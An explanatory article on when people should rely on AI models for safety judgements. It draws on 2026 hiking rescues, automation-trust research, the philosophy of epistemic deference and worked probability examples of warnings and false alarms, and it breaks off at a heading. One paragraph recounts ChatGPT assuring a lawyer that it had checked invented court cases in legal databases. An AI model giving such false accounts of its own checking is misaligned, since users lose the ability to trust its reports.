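# Trusting an AI assistant's judgement about safety: when to defer, and how assistants should communicate risk

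## What it means to rely on an assistant about safety

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a conversational program that people ask for information or advice. Each of these is built on a large language model (LLM), a system that developers train on text to produce text. People ask assistants about physical danger, including whether to start a hike under building clouds, drive through snow, board a flight, or wait until morning before seeing a doctor. They then have to decide how much to rely on the answer. The developer has to decide how the assistant should state a risk, so that people act on its advice when the advice is right and look elsewhere when it is wrong.

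### The Mount Shasta rescue

In early September 2026, American news outlets reported the rescue of three novice hikers from Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California with no marked trail to its summit. The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and what to pack. The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office called this "a critical misstep" because Gemini had advised "far less food and water than their group required", according to its press release in CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta after ascent planned with incorrect AI*.

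According to the same press release, the hikers left their base camp at about 8,400 feet at 3 a.m. on Sunday 30 August and reached the summit at 7 p.m. Rangers recommend turning back at noon, wherever a party is, so that hikers and any rescuers have daylight for the descent. According to a Forest Service account in Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, the men were at 11,000 feet at about 1 p.m., debated whether to turn back, and went on. Two hours later, at 12,800 feet, they met two other climbing parties. One advised them to turn around and the other encouraged them to continue. They continued, although they were "not feeling great". On the descent, the phone they used for navigation died, they strayed into a steep canyon in the dark, and one of them fell and injured his knee. They spent the night at roughly 11,000 feet without adequate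 food, water or warm layers. Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning. Attempts to lift them out by helicopter failed because of strong winds, so the party walked down.

That account of the afternoon does not involve Gemini. The men had also used YouTube and a smartphone app to plan the climb. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), Nick Meyers, the Forest Service's lead climbing ranger on the mountain, divided the blame. He said of the advice, "It wasn't terrible information," but added that the hikers had "poor mountain sense" and made some bad decisions.

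It is unclear whether Gemini or the hikers estimated that the climb would take eight hours. Engadget's *PSA* attributes the estimate to Gemini, but the sheriff's statement mentions only a "planned 8 hour ascent". If the estimate came from Gemini, it was a bad forecast that led the hikers to pack too little food. If it came from the hikers, the packing list may have suited the trip they described, but hardly the one they took, since the ascent alone lasted 16 hours. Either way, more food would have made the night easier to bear but would not have brought anyone down before dark. The rescue is good evidence that beginners will plan a serious climb around a chatbot's answers, but it offers only weak evidence of how much of the trouble those answers caused.

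### How common such cases are

Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that 2026 was the first year he had seen visitor incidents involving AI. He had counted three, and only this one needed a rescue. In an article for the magazine High Country News, *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, Peterson (2026) reported that in another of the three, a visitor had a map made with AI, which put major landmarks on the wrong side of a neighbouring peak. Peterson also describes the October rescue of a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain in British Columbia. Much of the news coverage focused on his use of Claude to help plan the hike, although he had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. According to NDTV's *16-Year-Old Hiker Rescued After AI-Planned Route Leaves Him Stranded On Cliff*, the rescue team's search manager said Claude had directed him onto the dangerous route,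 but the boy did not blame the AI and called the wrong turn his own mistake.

Such stories do not establish a trend. Meyers's office averages about a dozen rescues a year, and he told Peterson that 2026 looked like an average year. Search-and-rescue teams in Wyoming had received 312 calls by late October 2026, against 466 in the whole of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At that pace, the year would end near 385, well below 2025 and about level with 2024. Over the same period, the superintendent of Wyoming's Grand Teton National Park said, the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information went "from zero to 26%". Travel information includes much besides safety, so that figure is weak evidence of how many people asked a chatbot whether a route was dangerous. Rescuers also don't meet the hikers whom an assistant served well or persuaded to stay at home.

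A comparison with a *base rate* is missing. A base rate is how often an event occurs in the relevant class of cases, before considering the details of a particular case. The US Forest Service's *Mount Shasta Wilderness Climbing Ranger Report* (2025) provides figures for a rough estimate. About 5,000 to 6,000 people attempted Shasta in 2025, and rangers recorded one search, nine rescues and two deaths. One of these incidents happened in a different wilderness area, so the rate on Shasta was about one incident for every 500 climbers. Finding out whether AI planning makes climbing more dangerous would require calculating this rate separately for climbers who planned with an assistant and for similar climbers who did not.

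The choice of reference class also matters. Both of the 2025 deaths occurred on the Clear Creek route, which the three hikers took a year later. It is the easiest way up the mountain, but the rangers warn that hikers can easily wander off it into steep, glaciated ground in bad weather or poor visibility. For novices still climbing in mid-afternoon, the season's average probably understates the risk.

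Some search-and-rescue veterans see chatbots as only the latest tool to get people into trouble, after Instagram, Google Maps and the smartphone. Chris Flathmann, a computing professor at Clemson University who has studied AI in search and rescue, distinguishes them from social media in Mother Jones' *Using AI to plan backcountry trips Is getting people into big trouble* (2026), a reprint of Peterson's article. He says that social media may inspire a trip, whereas an AI tends to offer instructions, right or wrong, along with encouragement. A beginner inspired by a photograph of a summit still has to work out the food, route and timing, and might notice in doing so how little he knows. He loses that chance when a chatbot plans all three for him.

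### Trust, reliance and deference

The three hikers said afterwards, "We relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking." Automation researchers had been studying that kind of mistake for decades, and they distinguish several things that people treat as the same in everyday speech.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review by two engineers, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. The definition includes vulnerability because trust only matters when a person has something to lose if the agent fails.

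Trust in this sense is an attitude, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on advice, whatever one thinks of its source. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. This chain can break, as when an operator trusts an automatic system but has no time to switch it on. A hiker may also doubt a chatbot but still pack by its list because it is late and nobody at the ranger station is answering the phone.

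Other researchers define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper on the two definitions that AI researchers cite most often, joins them in a simple model: a person weighs their attitude toward the other party against the perceived risk, and the result is their willingness to rely on it. Applied to safety, the model explains how someone can have an accurate opinion of an assistant and still rely on it too much. Moderate confidence in an assistant is enough to justify following its restaurant tip but not its route down a glacier, and a beginner who underestimates the glacier's danger will treat the two alike.

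*Deference* goes further than reliance. A person defers when the assistant's judgement replaces their own in settling what they believe or do. The third of Meyers's incidents is a clear case. A woman pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign on Mount Shasta and, despite the sign, insisted that she was entitled to camp there because ChatGPT had told her so. The three hikers seem to have deferred to Gemini on what to pack. They did not defer to anyone on whether to carry on, since they heard two conflicting opinions from people on the mountain and made their own decision, which was a poor one.

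Flathmann uses the term "cognitive surrender" for people becoming so absorbed in working with an AI system that they stop thinking critically. He adds that when a machine appears to be an expert on a subject the user doesn't know, the user lacks the knowledge to notice its mistakes. Beginners, who have the most to gain from deferring to a good source, are also the least able to tell whether a source is good.

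### Too much reliance and too little

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lee and See give examples from industry of the two ways to fail at this, *over-reliance* and *under-reliance*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied too much on an automated navigation system and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators relied too little on automated controllers, rejecting them and losing much of the benefit they could have brought.

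Over-reliance and under-reliance on an assistant can each lead to either recklessness or caution. An assistant may give *false reassurance*, stating or implying that there is no danger when there is one, or raise a *false alarm*, warning of a danger that is absent. A hiker who cancels a safe trip because of a false alarm has over-relied, as has one who sets out because of false reassurance. A hiker who ignores a correct storm warning has under-relied and could die as a result.

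This definition is hard to apply in practice because users do not know whether the advice is right when they have to decide. They can instead adopt a policy, such as checking the assistant's answers about mountain routes with the ranger station but accepting its answers about trail snacks. Such a policy can be judged only over many occasions. A general disclaimer does little to help users form one. Digital Trends points out that Gemini carries the notice "Gemini is AI and can make mistakes". The notice is true, but it appears with good and bad answers alike, so it does not help users tell them apart.

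### What "is it safe?" asks

Suppose one of the hikers had asked an assistant "Is it safe to keep going?" at one in the afternoon, at 11,000 feet. The question has three parts: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the risk is worth taking.

Only the likelihood is a prediction that events can support or contradict. The usual test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. A single day can't show this, because a 10 percent chance of rain is compatible with both rain and sunshine. Lee and See also use the word in a different sense, for the match between a person's trust and a machine's abilities. Forecasts can be well calibrated in the first sense even if nobody trusts the forecaster.

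Calibration alone has limited value. An assistant that told every climber that the chance of an incident was one in 500 would be about right over a season like 2025. But that estimate would not have helped three tired men an hour behind the turnaround time, because their risk was by then far from the average.

Severity is a separate question, and judging it requires naming the harm. According to 2025 figures, the chance of dying on Mount Shasta was about one in 2,500 to 3,000, and the chance of being the subject of a search, rescue or recovery there was several times higher. "Low risk" could describe either. Severity also depends on the person. A cold night out that a fit climber with a sleeping bag may remember as an adventure could kill someone with a heart condition.

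Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much the summit matters to the hiker and what they would lose by turning around. A local who can come back next Saturday would lose almost nothing. Two people can accept the same forecast and the same description of the harm and reasonably choose differently, because each has a different *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking. An assistant might forecast better than any ranger and still be unable to tell whether the risk is worth taking for a user whose aims it does not know.

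An assistant that says only "yes, it's safe" answers all three parts at once without showing its reasoning. A user might care less about reaching the summit than the assistant assumed, and they can't separate that assumption from the forecast, which they would have accepted. The rangers' noon rule also combines a forecast and a value judgement in one instruction, but the rangers give their reason, which is daylight. Anyone who knows the reason can see that a party still climbing at one o'clock has already used up the margin of daylight the rule was meant to protect.

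### Companions, passengers and pilots

The kind of assistant also affects how useful its answer is and how readily the user relies on it. An *AI companion* is an assistant designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. A plain assistant may have no information about the user beyond the question, while a companion may have months of conversation that mention the user's bad knee and how much he wants to reach the summit. That can help it judge how severe the harm could be and whether the climb is worth the risk, though it gives it no better information about the weather. The user may also have reasons to listen to a companion that are unrelated to accuracy, such as affection or habit. Social responses to computers predate chatbots. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users liked computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred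 ones that said "perhaps". Experiments are needed to show how much a warm relationship changes reliance.

How much control the user has matters just as much. An airline passenger worried about a storm can only choose whether to board. Once the door closes, the passenger depends on the crew, and further answers from an assistant won't change the flight. A pilot can delay, carry more fuel, take another route, turn back or land somewhere else, and can keep making decisions until the aircraft lands. A pilot who relies too much on an assistant can therefore fail to step in. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash.

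Hikers are closer to pilots. The three men on Mount Shasta could have changed their plan at one o'clock and again at three. Both times they had better information than Gemini had when they packed their food, because they knew how slowly they were climbing, how much food they had left, and how they felt.

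## When it is rational to defer to a better-informed source

A beginner on a mountain usually knows less about mountaineering than an assistant can tell him, but more about his own circumstances that afternoon. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in that position should let a better-informed source's opinion replace his own reasons or weigh it along with them. Probability theory settles part of the dispute by showing when a person's own evidence should lead him to adjust an expert's estimate.

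### Replacing one's own judgement

*Preemption* is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority's judgement replaces one's own reasons instead of adding to them. In his view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. For example, a driver has her own reasons to slow down before a sharp bend. If the posted speed limit fits those reasons better than her guess would, she serves them best by keeping to it. She gains nothing by adjusting the limit for the sharpness of the bend, because the engineers already took that into account when they set it.

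Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if a person is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out alone, the authority's belief replaces that person's other reasons. The main support for her view is the track-record argument, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies it to AI systems. When a source reliably outperforms its user, a user who mixes his own opinion with the source's answers risks making them less accurate.

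Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions about mountain safety correctly, a beginner answers 60 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions they will disagree on about 42, and the assistant will be right on 36 of those. A beginner who always follows the assistant gets 90 answers right. If he instead trusts his own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, he gets 80.

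The case for preemption is strongest when the user has no useful evidence or no time to weigh it, which is why aviation's rules on collision warnings come close to preemption. The case also depends on whether the source is an authority for that particular user. Lange treats authority as a relation between two parties, so the same assistant could be an authority for a first-time hiker but not for a ranger.

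### What the user gives up

Critics raised several objections to preemption before anyone applied it to AI, and Lange argues that these objections are stronger when applied to AI. An authority can be wrong, and it may not have considered everything a layperson knows. A patient can ask whether the doctor has taken an allergy into account, but Lange fears that users will assume an AI system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know.

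Preemption also makes it hard to notice an absurd answer. An assistant might recommend half a litre of water for a full day's climb. The hiker remembers that he drinks more than that on a Sunday walk, but if the assistant's answer has replaced his own reasons about water, that memory no longer counts. Defenders of preemption can fairly reply that the absurdity is evidence about the source, and that a person may always reconsider whether a source deserves authority. But the hiker can detect the absurdity only by using what he knows about water, so he has to keep his own reasons available, at least as a check.

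A related worry is that if people who grow up trusting a bad authority let its judgement replace theirs, they lose the reasons that might have led them to leave. Lange thinks AI systems make this harder to escape because they don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert is struggling. This is too strong for chatbots, which often hedge. But if a chatbot hedges on good and bad answers alike, its hedges are no more useful than Gemini's standing disclaimer.

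Preemption can also leave users with a conclusion but no grounds for it. Lange gives the example of a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning and adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case most influenced it. Hikers would be in a similar position if the rangers did not explain the noon turnaround rule.

The last objection is that deferring can erode skill. A specialist who always defers may eventually be unable to check the system or cope when it fails, and a beginner may never acquire the skill at all. This is a good reason to practise judging the weather on easy walks, with the assistant's forecast as a check. During a thunderstorm, an accurate answer matters more than developing skill, so the objection is a poor reason to overrule a better source.

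### Weighing the answer with other evidence

On the *total evidence view*, an authority's judgement is one reason to weigh among others, even when it is by far the strongest. Lange adopts this view for AI and derives a practical rule from it, that a user should defer to an AI system that has proved to be an authority, except in four situations.

The user should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested, as when a program tested on X-rays gives advice on avalanches. The same applies if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, or if a comparably reliable source, such as a ranger, disagrees. The user should also hold back if they have independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, as a hiker who can see the sky may well have.

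When none of these exceptions applies, the user defers, much as he would under preemption, so the two views differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. The invented numbers illustrate this. When the assistant and the beginner disagree, the assistant is right about 86 percent of the time, so a beginner who weighs the two opinions correctly will always side with the assistant. He gets the same 90 answers right as someone who never consults his own opinion. He gains only a better sense of how sure to be, because when the two agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time.

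Weighing improves the answers when the user can identify the cases in which he knows something the assistant doesn't. Suppose that on 5 of the 100 questions he has seen something decisive, such as a washed-out bridge, and is right 95 percent of the time while the assistant is right only half the time. If he overrules it only on those five, his score rises from 90 to about 92. This gain is much smaller than the ten answers he would lose by always backing himself, though one question about a washed-out bridge may matter more than many minor ones. For a user who is much worse informed, weighing beats replacing only if he can tell which of his reasons are new to the assistant. Otherwise, he may do better to replace his judgement entirely.

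This assumes that the assistant has earned its authority. Lange concludes that few current AI systems will easily qualify, since they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks and some way for users to detect failures. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical validation. A general chatbot answering a question about a particular ridge has rarely had any comparable test, so the first exception will often apply regardless of what the user sees in the sky.

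### The expert rule

Probability theory makes the idea of deference more exact. Let A be an event, such as a storm this afternoon. To treat someone as an expert about A is to satisfy this condition for every value of x:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

If a user treats an assistant as an expert on storms and learns that it puts the chance of a storm at 5 percent, the user should do the same. The user has a reason to defer in this way if the assistant's forecasts are well calibrated on days like today.

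The condition covers a user who has learned the expert's probability and nothing else relevant. It does not specify what he should think once he learns more, so he can fully adopt the expert's probability and later depart from it on new information without inconsistency. Much of the disagreement between preemption and the total evidence view concerns users who have learned something more.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert in 2004. A *database expert* deserves deference because she has more information. An *analyst expert* deserves it because she is better at judging what a given body of information supports, even if she has less of it. If a database expert has all of the user's evidence and more, the user can simply take over her probability. An analyst may lack some of his evidence, which he should supply before taking over her answer. In symbols, where E is the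 user's evidence:

P(A | E, and the expert's probability for A given E is x) = x

An assistant with access to live weather data may be a database expert on pressure and wind across a whole region, and it may also be an analyst expert on what building clouds mean. But it doesn't count as either until somebody has checked its record, and the hiker has better information about the clouds over this ridge.

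### Clouds building over the ridge

Suppose an assistant gives a 5 percent chance of a storm this afternoon, and a hiker has good reason to accept that figure. On the ridge she then sees clouds building in a way that occurs on, say, 60 percent of stormy afternoons and 10 percent of dry ones, which makes it six times as likely before a storm.

*Bayes' rule*, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A 5 percent chance means odds of 5 to 95. The hiker multiplies the first number by six to get 30 to 95. To turn the odds back into a probability, she divides 30 by the total, 125, and gets 24 percent.

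Counting afternoons gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 afternoons with this forecast, 50 bring a storm and 950 stay dry. The clouds build on 30 of the stormy afternoons and 95 of the dry ones, so 30 of the 125 afternoons with building clouds end in a storm. For a hiker who sees the clouds, a storm is still less likely than not, but the chance is 24%, nearly five times the assistant's figure.

The calculation is wrong if the assistant had already used the same observation. Suppose the hiker had described the clouds in her question and the assistant had allowed for them properly. Its estimate without the clouds would have been just under 1 percent, and the 5 percent it gave her would already be the right answer. If she multiplied by six again, she would count the same clouds twice, as though they were 36 times more likely before a storm.

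Often the overlap is only partial. The assistant may not know about these clouds but may have used temperature and humidity readings that make clouds likely whether or not a storm follows. Suppose that on afternoons with such readings, clouds build before 80 percent of storms and on 40 percent of the days that stay dry. The clouds are then only twice as likely before a storm as on a dry day, so seeing them raises the probability of a storm to about 10 percent. She therefore needs to know how much more likely the clouds are before a storm than on a dry day, counting only afternoons on which the assistant would have given the same forecast.

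A beginner is unlikely to know that number. A guess of two gives her 10 percent, and a guess of twenty gives her 51 percent. Lange mentions asking the AI system for an updated assessment as one way to bring in new reasons, which fits Hall's distinction well. The hiker supplies the observation, and the assistant, if it has earned trust as an analyst, works out how much that observation matters. She should also ask whether the first figure already reflected local reports of cloud.

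### Letting the expert decide

The expert rule is too strict for experts who have doubts about themselves. Suppose a forecaster is only 70 percent sure that her probabilities are the ones an expert should have. Under the rule, a user who supposes that they are must adopt all her opinions, including her 70 percent confidence on this point. But on that supposition he is 100 percent sure of it, so he can't also be 70 percent sure. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) looks for a rule that allows deference to such modest experts.

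Hall and others had already proposed a repair, in which the user adopts the opinions the expert would hold if she learned that her opinions were the expert's. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule permits deferring to sources nobody should follow. Their example, retold with weather, is a forecaster who gives a storm a 20 percent chance whenever one is coming and an 80 percent chance whenever one isn't. Suppose a user who thinks a storm is 50 percent likely has to bet a dollar at even odds on whether one is coming. He expects to break even on average, but if he bets according to the forecaster's numbers, he loses the dollar every time. He still satisfies the repaired rule, because it concerns only what she would think after learning which opinion was the expert's, and in this example that would tell her the weather.

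Their alternative ties deference to decisions. A person defers to an expert if, for any decision, he would rather use the expert's probabilities than his own. They compare this with giving the expert power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call *total trust*. Under this condition, if the person learns that the expert's estimate of any uncertain quantity, such as the depth of snow on a pass or the cost of a rescue, is at least some number, his own estimate should be at least that number too. A version limited to the probabilities of events is too weak, because, as they show with an example, someone can satisfy it and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide.

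Total trust doesn't require adopting the expert's probabilities. Suppose another forecaster always gives a 90 percent chance of a storm when one is coming and a 20 percent chance when one isn't. A user who initially thinks a storm is 50 percent likely would gain by letting her probabilities guide any choice that depends on the storm. Yet if he hears her say 90 percent, he should be certain of a storm, because she says that only when one is coming. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an expert named Alice who is overconfident when she claims to be 75 percent sure. In the example, someone who must choose before hearing her opinion still does better to let her decide.

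These examples compare deferring with deciding alone. A user who can hear the forecast, correct it for a known bias and then choose will do at least as well as one who hands the choice over. But the benefit of the correction depends on knowing the bias, and a user who has to guess it faces the same difficulty as the beginner who has to guess how much the clouds matter.

A hiker does not need to defer to an assistant on every decision. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas, and they leave most of the theory of such local deference for later work. The power of attorney they describe also covers only probabilities, because the expert uses the user's own valuation of each outcome. Total trust in an assistant's forecasts therefore gives the user no reason to accept the value judgement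 in a bare "yes, it's safe".

### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

The rules above assume that a person has already found an expert. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* argues that the ordinary ways of recognising a good source fail with chatbots.

 Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, goes through five of them.

People trust established authorities, but Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk but not of the world. People also trust writers who sound like experts, since most people who learn to write like a physicist learn some physics too. A language model can learn the style without learning the physics. Magnus thinks readers can still reject ridiculous answers by checking whether they are plausible. But plausibility isn't enough reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot may present a guess exactly as it presents a fact.

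A fourth method is to test a source on questions one can already answer. This works for human experts because it would be a coincidence if an expert's reliability ended exactly where the listener's knowledge does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT explained a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then gave terrible answers about a closely related but obscure thesis. Likewise, a hiker who finds an assistant right about boots and parking has learned little about whether its advice on glaciers is reliable. The fifth method is to compare several sources. Asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little in Magnus's view, and someone who also consults good traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

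Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and part of his argument is now dated. He says that genuine citation requires consulting sources, which many assistants can now do by searching the web. An assistant that retrieves an official forecast has a connection to the weather that a model working only from its training text lacks. His point about testing holds up better, because developers keep changing their systems and accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question. Good forecasts from last year's version are weak support for applying the expert rule to this year's. Magnus also recalls two lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had assured one of them that it had checked the cases in legal databases, which it could not do. The hiker who asks whether a forecast already included the clouds could get an equally worthless assurance.

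Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025, Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective) argues that language models should not count as authorities. Mizrahi uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. He argues that a machine deserves no epistemic respect if it produces such speech or cannot take responsibility for what it produces. He is arguing against the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who wants to widen the concept of authority to include language models whose outputs reliably indicate the truth.

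SERRC has since published Hauswald's response, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question in the title is a good one. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly believe it because its reading depends on the temperature. Finding out whether a chatbot's answers depend on conditions on the mountain in a similar way requires testing, because its lack of concern for truth doesn't settle the question.

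The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent can give reasons in a conversation and answer for them. A ranger who sends people onto a dangerous slope may have to explain herself, which gives her a motive to check and to admit when she doesn't know. Her accountability matters most when a user has no record of the source's accuracy, and it is then a sensible reason to prefer her word to a chatbot's. He can rely on a thermometer or a forecasting program, which can't be held accountable, if it has a long and relevant record.

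### Deference in proportion to reliability

Psychotherapy is a harder case for deference than weather forecasting, because later events seldom show whether the advice was right. Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues, in *Human-Like Epistemic Trust*, examine the problems with applying epistemic trust, a concept developed for trust between people, to conversational AI in mental healthcare. Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, agrees with them that such systems do not meet the conditions for this kind of trust. But Lange points out that patients will treat the systems' answers as reasons anyway, and asks how much weight patients should give those answers.

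Lange argues that the weight we give a system's advice should be proportional to its demonstrated reliability and should depend on the context. A patient may reasonably give some weight to a chatbot's suggestion about sleep without treating the chatbot as a confidant who knows her. Lange thinks preemption is especially harmful in therapy because it undermines the self-knowledge and critical reflection that therapy is supposed to develop. A patient who lets a chatbot interpret her feelings misses part of the point of treatment. This objection has less force for a hiker who follows a good weather forecast, because his aim is to get off the mountain before the lightning, and following the forecast achieves that.

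Lange leaves open whether users can keep their deference in proportion over time. People tend to attribute human qualities to conversational systems during long use, and he worries that deference may become the kind of trust he agrees is inappropriate. In the storm example, a user might at first revise an assistant's 5 percent estimate when clouds appear. After months of friendly conversation, she might leave it at 5 percent while the clouds build, even though its forecasts have become no more accurate.

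## Turning a probability into a decision

A hiker who accepts an assistant's estimate of a 5 percent chance of a storm still has to decide whether to go. Since the early twentieth century, meteorologists have used a short calculation for this step, the *cost-loss rule*, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. It also shows why a user can have good reason to trust an assistant's warnings but not its reassurances.

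### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of a precaution, such as cancelling the hike, and L the loss the hiker suffers if a storm catches her. If she cancels, she pays C whatever the weather does. If she goes and the probability of a storm is p, she loses L on that share of such days and nothing on the rest, so going costs her p × L on average. Cancelling is cheaper when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

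p > C / L

The ratio C/L is her action threshold. If cancelling costs her $100 in a lost permit and a wasted drive, and she puts the harm of being caught in a storm at $5,000, her threshold is 100/5,000, or 2 percent. She should cancel a trip that is "95 percent safe", because a 5 percent chance of a storm costs her $250 on average, more than the $100 she loses by cancelling. The phrase "95 percent safe" sounds reassuring only because it leaves out how bad the storm would be.

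The rule minimises average loss over many decisions. Someone who couldn't recover from a single bad outcome has reason to act at a lower probability. She can allow for this by setting L according to how much the loss would hurt her, not just what it would cost to repair. It is hard to put a value on death, but nobody treats it as an infinite loss, since people accept a small risk of it when they drive to a trailhead.

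Each precaution also has its own threshold. A headlamp is easy to carry, so it is worth packing even if the chance of being out after dark is tiny. Cancelling a trip that someone has planned for a year needs much stronger reasons. The same forecast can therefore justify both packing the headlamp and going on the trip.

### A correct forecast with the wrong verdict

Suppose a second hiker has flown in for the same trip, and cancelling would cost him $400. If he also values the harm of being caught at $5,000, his threshold is 8 percent, so he should go on a day when the local hiker should stay at home. If an assistant tells them both "it's safe to go", or tells them both to cancel, it gives one of them bad advice even though the forecast is correct.

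The value judgement in a bare verdict is therefore an assumed ratio of cost to loss, whether or not the developer chose it deliberately. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) credits Roulston and Smith with the related point that a forecast that simply announces what will happen implicitly assumes how many false alarms people will tolerate. The assistant could also ask what is at stake for the user. If it does neither, the user has to work out what a warning, or the lack of one, implies about the risk.

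### What a warning tells the user, and what silence does

Suppose storms come on 5 percent of days, and the assistant warns on 80 percent of the stormy days and 10 percent of the calm ones. Over 1,000 days, the results look like this:

| | Storm | Calm | Total | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All days | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

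The local hiker, with her 2 percent threshold, should cancel when the assistant warns of a storm and go when it doesn't, because the chance of a storm is far above 2 percent after a warning and below it otherwise. She should cancel even though 95 of the 135 warnings are false alarms, because cancelling costs her so little compared with being caught in a storm. Following the assistant costs her $63.50 a day on average, against $100 if she always cancels and $250 if she never does.

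Suppose a man with a heart condition puts L at $20,000, which lowers his threshold to 0.5 percent. The assistant is as accurate for him as for the local hiker, but when it gives no warning, the chance of a storm is still 1.2 percent. That is more than twice his threshold, so he shouldn't rely on its silence. If he follows the assistant anyway, he loses $213.50 a day on average, over twice the cost of staying at home every time.

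To help him, the developer would have to reduce the number of storms the assistant misses. If it warned on 46 of the 50 stormy days instead of 40, the chance of a storm after silence would be just under 0.5 percent. Halving the false alarms would raise the chance of a storm after a warning from 30 to 46 percent, but it would barely help him, because the chance after silence would only fall to 1.1 percent. Users can therefore learn little about whether silence is safe from how often the warnings prove right.

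The base rate also matters. In a month when storms come on 20 percent of days, there is a 5 percent chance of a storm when the same assistant gives no warning, even if it catches the same share of storms as before. The local hiker, who could rely on its silence in a quiet month, should not do so in this one.

### Compliance with alarms and reliance on their absence

Trusting "it is dangerous" and trusting "it is fine" therefore need separate justification. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes *compliance*, which means acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which means carrying on as normal because there is no alarm. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to cover acting on either message.

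Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit system that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who acts when the warning light comes on is complying with the system, while one who stops checking for ice because the light is off is relying on it. Meyer had suggested this distinction three years earlier, after the experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which participants failed to make the best use of a warning system's information, whether or not it was valid.

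A chatbot's silence about a risk is harder to interpret than an unlit warning light, because a pilot knows what the light monitors. If a chatbot's answer about a hike doesn't mention lightning, the chatbot may have checked the forecast and found nothing, or it may not have checked.

This can make silence much less reliable without affecting the warnings. Suppose the assistant checks the weather for only half of the 1,000 days and never warns on the others. It now stays silent on 30 of the 50 stormy days, and the chance of a storm after silence rises from 1.2 to 3.2 percent, which is above the local hiker's threshold. A warning still means a 30 percent chance of a storm, so a user who judged the assistant by its warnings would not notice the problem. Users need to know that the assistant checked before they treat its silence as a sign that a storm is unlikely.

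### Why not always err towards caution?

Being caught in a storm is fifty times as bad for the local hiker as cancelling. One could argue that an assistant that doesn't know what is at stake for its user should therefore always lean towards caution, since a false alarm is much less bad than a disaster.

For many users this is right. Suppose the developer makes the assistant more cautious, so that it warns on 96 percent of stormy days but also on 40 percent of calm ones. When it gives no warning, the chance of a storm is now only about 0.3 percent, low enough for even the man with the heart condition to go out. His average cost from following the assistant falls to about $83 a day, less than the cost of always staying at home. The local hiker's cost also falls, from $63.50 to about $53.

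For the visitor who loses $400 by cancelling, the average cost rises from $104 to $181 a day, because the assistant now tells him to give up many trips that would have gone well. The best level of caution depends on the ratio of cost to loss, so a cautious default suits precautions that are minor compared with the harm, such as carrying extra water, better than it suits expensive ones.

Caution also makes warnings less informative. The more cautious assistant warns on 428 days out of 1,000, and a storm follows only 11 percent of those warnings. An assistant that warned every day would never miss a storm, but a storm would follow only 5 percent of its warnings, which is the base rate, so the user would learn nothing from them.

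These calculations assume that users obey every warning. If the extra false alarms led the local hiker to ignore about one warning in eighteen, she would lose the whole benefit of the assistant's added caution. Whether added caution helps therefore depends partly on how people respond to repeated false alarms.

### Do false alarms weaken the response?

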